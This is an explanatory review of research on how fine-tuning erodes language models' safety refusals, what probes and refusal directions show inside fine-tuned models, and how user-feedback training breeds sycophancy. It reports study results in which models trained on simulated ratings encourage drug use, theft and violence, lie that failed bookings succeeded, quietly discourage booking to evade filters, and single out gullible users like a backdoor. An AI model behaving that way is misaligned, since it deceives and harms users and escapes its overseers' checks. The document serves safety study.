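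Examples within a single dataset also differ greatly in how much they weaken refusals. In Bach and colleagues' comparison of large-gradient and medium-gradient examples from Dolly, the Qwen model's harmful compliance rate rose from 2.1 percent before training to 5.8 percent after training on medium-gradient examples, 12.7 percent on random ones and 18.4 percent on large-gradient ones. For Llama, the rate rose from 3.2 percent to 4.9, 9.8 and 15.1 percent, respectively. In a further comparison, examples with the smallest gradients did even less damage than medium ones, but the models learned the tasks slightly less well.

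The examples that caused harm appeared benign. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly examples, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the large-gradient group and 54.6 in the medium-gradient group. Because the examples with large gradients also tended to have short answers, the experiment cannot show whether gradient size or answer length caused the harm.

Short answers are the most harmful part of Dolly, yet exam questions, whose answers are also short, do little harm. This may be because exam datasets repeat a fixed format, so the model can learn to be terse only when it sees that format. Dolly's short answers follow requests that resemble ordinary user messages, so what the model learns from them may carry over to harmful requests. This explanation would fit Eiras and colleagues' results with rewritten questions, but neither team tested it.

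Training on more data does not necessarily cause more damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes selecting unusual examples from the Dolly dataset and training on different numbers of them. The harm peaked at around 50 to 100 examples and then declined, possibly because larger selections included more examples unrelated to safety.

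### Settings, chance and repetition

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples each step averages over. Qi and colleagues found that training on the same Alpaca data with a higher learning rate and smaller batches made Llama-2 lose more of its refusals. Extra passes through the data did not always reduce refusals further, probably because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Ung and colleagues also saw more forgetting when they raised the learning rate for the second task.

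In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning often makes models less safe because of poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. They reduced Llama models' unsafe answers from 16 percent to about 5 percent by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps, without making the models less useful. This is plausible under the interference account, which implies that halving the weight change removes three quarters of the damage.

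Customers may still have a reason to choose the riskier settings, because the higher learning rate gave better accuracy on most tasks in the *DataRx* experiments. A pharmacy that picks the version that best answers its product questions may therefore pick one that has lost more of its refusals, unless it also measures refusals. Kim and colleagues showed that the trade-off between accuracy and refusals can be much milder than people had assumed, at least for the Llama models and instruction-style datasets they used.

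Chance also has a large effect. Cao and colleagues repeated each training run with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed between otherwise identical runs by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Comparing two datasets or defences using a single run of each therefore provides weak evidence unless the gap is large.

Deployed models may go through many updates, but most experiments stop after one. Bach and colleagues trained models on four datasets in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, Qwen2.5 complied with 37 percent of harmful requests, Llama-3.1 with 44 percent and the smaller Qwen3 with 17 percent. They froze the original weights and trained only LoRA adapters, but this did not protect the refusals.

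These rates are much higher than those after the single updates on Dolly. Bach and colleagues also used a learning rate five times as high, so repetition may not be the reason. The rates varied widely between stages, with a standard deviation of 23 points for Llama, so the average is a poor guide to the rate after any particular update.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The experiments above all used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Cho and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful prompts from five test sets before and after training. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

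The average for reinforcement learning combines models with very different starting points. Two of the runs began with a mathematics model that already gave harmful answers to 63 percent of the largest test set, and training reduced that to 53 percent in one run and 38 percent in the other. Models that began with more safety training did not improve. On the same test set, the 7-billion-parameter assistant's harmful answers rose from 14 percent to 15 percent after training on code and to 17 percent after training on mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter assistant's rose from 10 to 16 percent, the only one of these increases that is clearly larger than chance. The results suggest that this kind of training slightly reduces refusals in an assistant that already refuses harmful requests.

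The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also confounded, because the two supervised models, OpenThinker and s1.1, differed from the reinforcement learning models in both training method and training data. Both were public releases that other teams had trained on their own data. A better test would train the same assistant on the same problems by both methods.

It's also unclear what kept the reinforcement learning models safe. The penalty for moving away from the original model had a strength β of 0.001 or less in Cho and colleagues' own runs, probably too little to keep the model close to the original. Early stopping may have helped, and so may training the model on its own answers. The rewards were also unrelated to harmful requests, unlike rewards based on users' reactions.

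### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost some of its refusals usually behaves as before until someone asks for something harmful. Emergent misalignment is a different failure, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after they trained models to write insecure code and the models began giving harmful answers to harmless questions. The equivalent for the pharmacy would be an assistant that was trained on wrong advice about doses and also started giving malicious advice about money or marriage.

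*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, covers both training methods. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on example answers and trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning on 6,000 prompts. Other models graded o3-mini's answers, some rewarding vulnerable code or inaccurate advice and others rewarding good answers. The models trained with good graders never became misaligned, so the harm came from what the graders rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

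The researchers also used a version of o3-mini that had gone through similar training but without any safety data. This helps separate emergent misalignment from forgetting, because the model has no safety training to forget. If it starts to misbehave broadly, it must have learned to do so from the new training.

Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) concluded in an early policy brief on their experiments, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, that fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails and reveals undesirable behaviour that was already there, without adding any. That may be right for benign data, but emergent misalignment suggests that bad data can also add undesirable behaviour.

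Researchers need different tests to detect the two failures. A list of harmful requests can show that refusals have weakened, while harmless, open-ended questions are needed to find out whether a model has started to offer harmful content that no one requested. The booking-support experiments included both tests, with a set of philosophical questions as the second, but few of the other studies of benign fine-tuning did.

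### Limits of before-and-after tests

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, because outsiders can fine-tune them freely. The exceptions are GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the largest current models lose their refusals as easily, and OpenAI's withdrawal of its fine-tuning service will make that harder to find out.

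The tests are also short. A typical one gives the model a few hundred separate requests and checks one reply to each. Cao and colleagues cut replies off after 128 tokens. A real user can rephrase a request or spread it over several messages, and an assistant that refuses at first may later comply. The researchers also chose a fixed training dataset in advance, whereas a company that trains on live feedback doesn't know exactly what its users will send.

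Almost every study relies on an automated judge, and the choice of judge can change the result. Kim and colleagues matched keywords, which can count nonsense as compliance. Cho and colleagues used two trained classifiers that sometimes disagreed. For one run of the mathematics model on the largest test set, the average harm score from one classifier barely changed, from 2.9 to 2.8 out of 4, while the share of answers that the other called harmful fell from 63 to 38 percent. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on 98.7 percent of answers, which is reassuring, but two language models can make the same mistakes. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), people also read the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them, a check that more studies could use.

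Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety evaluations become less consistent after fine-tuning. This is another reason to be careful with small differences between single runs.

Refusals are only one part of safety. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks but warns that the average is not a complete measure of safety, and it reports over-refusal separately. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) shows why over-refusal needs to be measured. It describes a control experiment that trained models towards refusals, which the researchers had to leave unresolved because a model that refused indiscriminately would pass every safety test they had.

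Other kinds of safety can also change while refusals stay the same. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that training on programming examples made a model better at Python and more prone to stereotypes, while training on medical exam questions generally lowered its truthfulness. In one other setting, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were tracking. A test made up only of harmful requests would have missed all three changes.

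## Measurements inside fine-tuned models

Suppose the health assistant refused to explain how to poison a relative in March, but explains it in April after training on the pharmacy's conversations. The April model may no longer represent that request differently from a question about cough syrup, or it may still represent the two differently but no longer act on the difference. Both cases give the same harmful compliance rate, so researchers cannot distinguish them with before-and-after tests. They instead examine the model's internal states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

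### Probes and the refusal direction

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as harmfulness, from these states. A linear probe gives a state h the score w·h + b. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low, without changing the model. If the probe then classifies new requests correctly, the states contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show whether the model depends on that information.

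After an update, researchers can fit a new probe or reuse the old one. A probe fitted to the updated April model might succeed by finding the information in a rearranged form that the rest of the model doesn't use. A frozen probe, fitted to the March model and applied unchanged to the April model, tests whether the information can still be read in the original way.

The refusal direction comes from a related method. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's states over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and several token positions, and kept the difference that best controlled refusals. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the states stopped most refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless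 requests. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers changed the states and saw the behaviour change.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identified a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing that judgment. A model could therefore lose either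 its ability to judge harmfulness or its tendency to refuse while keeping the other.

### Readings from 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues tested whether this happens in benign fine-tuning. They trained seven chat models with LoRA on five datasets, three times each, which gave 105 fine-tuned models. An eighth model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, added 15 more. Training all the weights of two of the models on three of the datasets added the last 18. Refusals counted as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138. The 105 LoRA models show how much depended on the data:

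| Training data | Models with weakened refusals | Change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 21 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 18 of 21 | Median rise of 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | Median rise of 15 points |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3 of 21 | A few points, except in OLMo-2-13B |
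| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | A few points |

Fine-tuning OLMo-2-13B on the mathematics problems raised its compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 percentage points. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did. It weakened them in all 18 cases, and the resulting models complied with 41 to 84 percent of harmful requests.

Cao and colleagues then took readings at two places. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second was the last of the few fixed tokens that chat software adds after the request to start the assistant's turn, where the model computes the first token of its answer. They fitted probes to each original model on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, froze the probes, and tested them on another 288 requests of each kind. They measured separation as the difference between the two groups' average probe scores divided by the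 spread of the scores. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained, first for models with weakened refusals and then for the others.

| Reading | Last token of the request | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Linear probe fitted again after training | 1.03 / 1.02 | 0.67 / 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 / 1.01 | 0.51 / 0.90 |
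| Frozen linear probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 / 0.94 | 0.46 / 0.89 |
| Control: frozen probe for the request's length | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the frozen linear probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in every model, keeping between 0.97 and 1.13 of its original separation even in one that complied with 92 percent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation fell to roughly 0.4 of its original value in models whose refusals had weakened, because the gap between the average scores shrank to about 0.53 of its original size and the spread grew by a factor of about 1.3. Harmful requests moved toward the harmless ones, which stayed where they were. The probe's original cut-off missed a median of 39 percent of harmful requests at this point, compared with at most 3 percent at the end of the request. Refitting the probe recovered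 some of the separation, so part of the loss came from a rearrangement of the information.

Cao and colleagues illustrate the change with a request for instructions for robbing a bank. They rescaled the probe's scores so that the original model's average was 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, the request scored 1.02 just before the answer, and the model refused. After training on Alpaca, it scored 0.52, and the model began its answer by advising the user to plan the heist. After training on mathematics problems, it scored 1.01, and the model refused. The frozen probe still classified the request as harmful in all three models when applied at the end of the request.

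The score indicates a tendency but doesn't determine the model's response in every case. In the same Alpaca-trained model, the score for a request for tools that collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The score for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. The score for a question about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, yet the model still declined, with a warning in place of its usual refusal. In general, scores had changed most for the requests that models complied with. Scores in the original model did little to predict which requests would get through, so these weren't simply borderline cases.

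Across all 138 models, the separation that remained just before the answer fell as harmful compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87. In the original models, the probe at this position flagged nearly all harmful requests from new sources, but it also flagged 47 to 83 percent of harmless requests written to sound harmful. It therefore seems to measure an inclination to refuse more than harmfulness itself, and it should follow refusals closely because it is taken one step before the answer. Fine-tuning also disturbed the length reading, used as a control, at this position. But the harmfulness reading kept more of its separation than the length reading in models that still refused, and less in models whose refusals weakened, so general disturbance doesn't explain the pattern.

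The result at the end of the request also needs qualifying, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and the probes may have partly learned to recognise the collections' styles. On requests from other sources, the probes were less accurate even in the original models, and a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request survived where refusals had weakened. That is still far more than the 0.46 just before the answer.

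The changes came early in the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals. The separation before the answer had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50 and 22 by the end. Compliance is not the same quantity as the safety loss, but these runs show no sign of the long stable period that Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law predicts, unless that period ended before step 25.

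### Where refusals fail

Guo and colleagues examined a Llama model before and after training on 100 Alpaca examples. They decoded each layer's state as if it were the final layer's and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. After training, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' measurements, in which the model still responds to harmfulness, but too weakly to refuse.

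To find the cause, Guo and colleagues copied states from the original model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9 percent of the original margin between refusal and compliance, and they conclude that the final layer is mainly responsible. But that state almost completely determines the answer's first word, so copying it would restore most of the margin wherever the damage arose. Cao and colleagues found that the loss was already visible halfway through the network in five of the eight models they studied.

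In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on up to 100 harmful examples, so their results concern deliberate damage. They then copied one layer's states from the original model into the fine-tuned one for every token, including each token of the answer as the model wrote it. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, copying layer 15 raised refusals from almost none to between 77 and 91 percent, compared with 92 to 96 percent before fine-tuning. The later layers had also changed, but they could still produce refusals when they received undamaged states. The copying result doesn't mean that refusals depend on one fixed place, because when the researchers protected the layers they had identified and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, the later layers changed instead and all six models lost their refusals.

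Harmful training also disturbed the probe readings more than benign training did. A frozen probe applied just before the answer still scored the harmful request higher in 75 to 99.5 percent of harmful-harmless pairs, but classifying requests with its original cut-off was often little better than guessing. A classifier given only the words of the requests ranked about 84 percent of the pairs correctly, so a good ranking can partly reflect vocabulary.

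### Readable information that a model may not use

The intact readings may be poor evidence of how well safety training has survived. Lee and colleagues fitted probes to three base models with no safety training, and the probes ranked 91 to 94 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 95 to 98 percent for the safety-trained versions. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also finds that harmfulness can be read from base models, and concludes that later training mainly strengthens the computation that produces refusals. The ability to tell harmful from harmless therefore comes mostly from pretraining. If the fine-tuned health assistant still separates poison from cough syrup, it has kept an ability it had before safety training.

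A probe may also find information that plays no part in the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that reads from a Gemma model whether a statement is true. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. Conversely, a probe can miss information that the model uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that some states affected the answer even though probes recovered little from them, while others contained a readable count but no longer affected the answer.

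The original assistant may therefore have refused because of some other feature, which fine-tuning erased, while the probe read a feature the assistant didn't use. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. Researchers could test this by steering the states at the end of the request along the harmfulness direction in both the original and fine-tuned models. If steering produced refusals in the original model but not in the fine-tuned one, the damage would lie between recognising harm and refusing.

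### How quickly refusals return

Retraining provides evidence that doesn't depend on probes. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples had removed models' refusals, retraining on ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals in fine-tuned models with a single example, a question about bypassing security checks paired with a short refusal, which they trained on ten times. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples had raised its compliance with harmful requests from 1.5 to 95.5 percent, and the single refusal lowered it to zero. The refusal also lowered the rate to zero after benign training on database queries, mathematics and conversation summaries, which had raised it to between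 8 and 31 percent. In GPT-4.1, the rate returned to zero from 12.4 percent with the ten examples that OpenAI's service requires. Results depended on which refusal was used. In a Llama-2 model that complied with 95 percent of harmful requests, a refusal about malware left the rate at 16 percent, while two of the three general refusals lowered it to zero.

After training on one refusal about computer security, a model refused requests about fraud or violence but still wrote database queries. It could hardly have learned this from one example if fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so it must have generalised using some distinction it already had. This partly answers the objection to probes, because the retrained model acts on that distinction whether or not a probe detects the same one.

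Two doubts remain. The first is that a model could also reach zero by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Zhang and colleagues checked task performance and general ability, but those tests contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The repaired models often complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals did. Mistral went from 23.6 percent before any fine-tuning to 16.4 percent after the repair, so the extra example did more than restore the old behaviour. Lee and colleagues saw over-refusal with one repair they tried, which brought refusals back to 98 percent but raised over-refusal to 66 percent. The second doubt is that refusals may be easy to teach to any model. If one example worked equally well on a base model, fast recovery would not show that the fine-tuned model had kept anything from its safety training.

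Researchers have also restored refusals by changing the weights directly. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports that removing apparent noise from the fine-tuning update restored refusals without using safety data. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that the original safety behaviour stays within reach after fine-tuning, and its method recovered the pattern in a Qwen model within three steps. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest components of each layer's update, which returned refusals to between 76 and 100 percent in four models that had been fine-tuned briefly. When Llama was trained for eight passes through the harmful data instead of three, the same repair recovered only 35 percent of the original refusals. Such repairs are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because undoing part of an update moves the weights back towards the original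 model.

### Whether "forgetting" is the right word

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's underlying knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge to a task, which the paper calls task alignment. It calls a drop in performance spurious forgetting when only task alignment has declined, and its cases include safety training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) adds that measuring accuracy at one moment cannot show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

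By that standard, the health assistant still recognises that poisoning is harmful. Safety training taught it little about that, since base models already separate such requests from harmless ones. The assistant lost the refusal behaviour that safety training had taught it. Catastrophic forgetting is still a fair description of that loss, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model can no longer recognise harm.

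Longer training can also cause a more ordinary kind of forgetting. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of a safety-trained Llama model on 5,000 Alpaca examples, its score on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 63 to 28 percent, close to chance. Fifty safety examples restored the model's refusals, but its exam score stayed at 28 percent.

### What this means for repair

The evidence so far suggests that after a short benign fine-tune, developers mainly need to retrain the model to refuse requests it still recognizes as harmful, which takes much less data than teaching it to recognize harm again. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, they would need examples of many kinds of harm, and a few stock refusals would probably leave gaps. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together.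 The method is mainly meant to counter prompts designed to get around refusals, so developers would need to test separately whether the tie survives later updates.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. This may work less well after harmful training, because Lee and colleagues put the direction back into Llama's damaged states and recovered few refusals. Restoring the original direction may also be unnecessary, since replay can restore refusals even as the refusal direction rotates.

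If the model doesn't use the information a probe reads, strengthening that information won't restore refusals, and a good probe score after a repair would falsely reassure developers. They therefore need to test the repaired model's behavior and repeat those tests after the next update, because refusals that one example can restore may be lost again just as easily.

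## What models learn from ordinary users' ratings

Users' ratings can reward a model for giving harmful answers, which the data in the benign fine-tuning experiments did not do. For example, a 49-year-old smoker might ask the health assistant whether it is too late to quit, half hoping to hear that it is. If the assistant says yes, he may well give it a thumbs-up, and the next update will make that answer more likely.

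### Training on simulated users

Testing this on real people would be slow and, for topics such as drug use, hard to justify. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated users instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its answers from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a form of preference tuning that can use separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers to the same request. They repeated this cycle, collecting new conversations with the updated model each round, until the ratings stopped rising. A company that regularly retrained its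 chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would follow the same cycle.

The conversations began from about 128,000 generated situations of four kinds:

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to continue | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
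| Advice on a risky choice | The conversation after they had made the choice, which the simulation made pleasant | Leave out the risks, so that more users made the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for permission to take medicines from work and sell them. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful after the same training.

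Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices tended to turn out well in the short term. The experiments therefore show that this kind of feedback can teach a safety-trained model to deceive and manipulate, but not how often this happens in real products.

### Users who are easy to influence

Most people who ask for help with drinking would probably rate honest advice above encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. One group, which they call gameable, gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the other preferred sound advice. The model also saw notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned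 to encourage their harmful habits while treating nearly everyone else properly.

The model could learn to identify gameable users even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In later runs, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use gullibility. In another run, the groups' opening messages did not differ, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. In that run, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

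The result works like a backdoor, though no attacker planted it. If 2 percent of users are gameable, a random sample of 200 would include only about four who trigger the behaviour. A test without any notes about users might not trigger it at all.

A small group of users can also have a large influence because training on ratings uses the most extreme ratings. Suppose a company trains on the best-rated 6.25 percent of its conversations. If 2 percent of users gave all the most enthusiastic ratings, they could supply almost a third of the positive examples.

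### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding safety data to every round, a form of replay. This data conflicted with the reward signal, and the harmful behaviour declined only a little, even when safety data made up as much as 75 percent of the training set.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was reliably the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder for them to notice.

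In the therapy and political settings, the filters removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. In the other two settings, the filters missed much of the harm, even though the researchers had told the booking filter that users could not see errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

Standard tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and when only 2 percent of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapy conversations much safer. Another language model could detect the more blatant harm in conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators don't usually have access to these.

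The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, and often included manipulating or deceiving the user for their supposed benefit. A monitor that reads the reasoning might catch some of this, but written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

### How much people reward agreement

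All of this depends on users rating harmful answers highly, so it matters how real people rate. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse when preference tuning makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. They start from the same ideal result as Cho and colleagues, in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

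Suppose a user of the health assistant believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant agrees 20 percent of the time. If agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction and β = 0.5, training raises the rate of agreement to 40 percent. If the assistant had agreed only 1 percent of the time, training would raise the rate to 2.7 percent. Ratings therefore change the rate most when the model already gave both answers fairly often.

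The average reward can also be a poor guide to which answers training will make more common, because the same ratings can have opposite effects depending on how hard a developer optimizes for them. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is so charming that it scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3, and training with β = 2 makes them more common. With β = 0.5, training follows the reward more aggressively, and the few charming answers get so much weight that agreement becomes more common instead.

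Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and correction earned it on the rest. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had earned more and fell on the others.

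They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with a false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20 percent. They prove that the right penalty prevents a rise in agreement while changing the outcome of training as little as possible, but they haven't trained a model with it. A developer would need a reliable way to detect both the false belief and the agreement, including when a model agrees only by leaving something out.

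They also conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it. In chat products, nearly every thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether people prefer validating answers, using three sets of human judgments. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged answers as if the requests were their own, and they preferred the more validating answer 10.6 percentage points more often than the less validating one. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right.

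The results change when the user is wrong. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena it was also larger for high stakes (16.3 points) than for low stakes (7.8). This is worrying because Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to a live product. Comparing the datasets isn't a clean test of the conjecture about rating answers to one's own questions, since they also differ in their topics, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

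Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small Llama model with judges that either stressed or played down those values. Stressing them increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

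Most sycophancy may not come from ratings, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. Before preference tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were afterward. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came later, when reinforcement learning that included automatically checkable answers raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions from 82 to 94 percent.

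Yang and colleagues make a good case that developers should also look for sycophancy in their example answers. Their result is weaker evidence about live updates, because these models went through one preference-tuning stage on a fixed dataset, while a product might be trained repeatedly on its users' reactions. The two findings are also compatible, because if earlier training leaves a model agreeing about half the time, even a modest reward for agreement can make it agree much more often.

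### Hearts as a reward signal

Meta has trained a model using reactions from users of its Meta AI chatbot, who can add a heart, called a Love Reaction, to an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict hearts, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

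The researchers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They compared the three versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent with a weight of 0.3. Since only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, a 28 percent increase means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10. That is more than chance would explain in a test of this size, but it doesn't measure what users thought of the other 9,987 messages.

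The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the reward for hearts was too strong, the model also began ending its answers with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in Han and colleagues' offline tests, although they describe both as maintained. Helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

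In this experiment, the reward model also sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering such cases out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. This works only if the safety reward is strong enough and covers the requests that users dislike having refused.

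### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure in a deployed product involved GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained its updates with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. Its developers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

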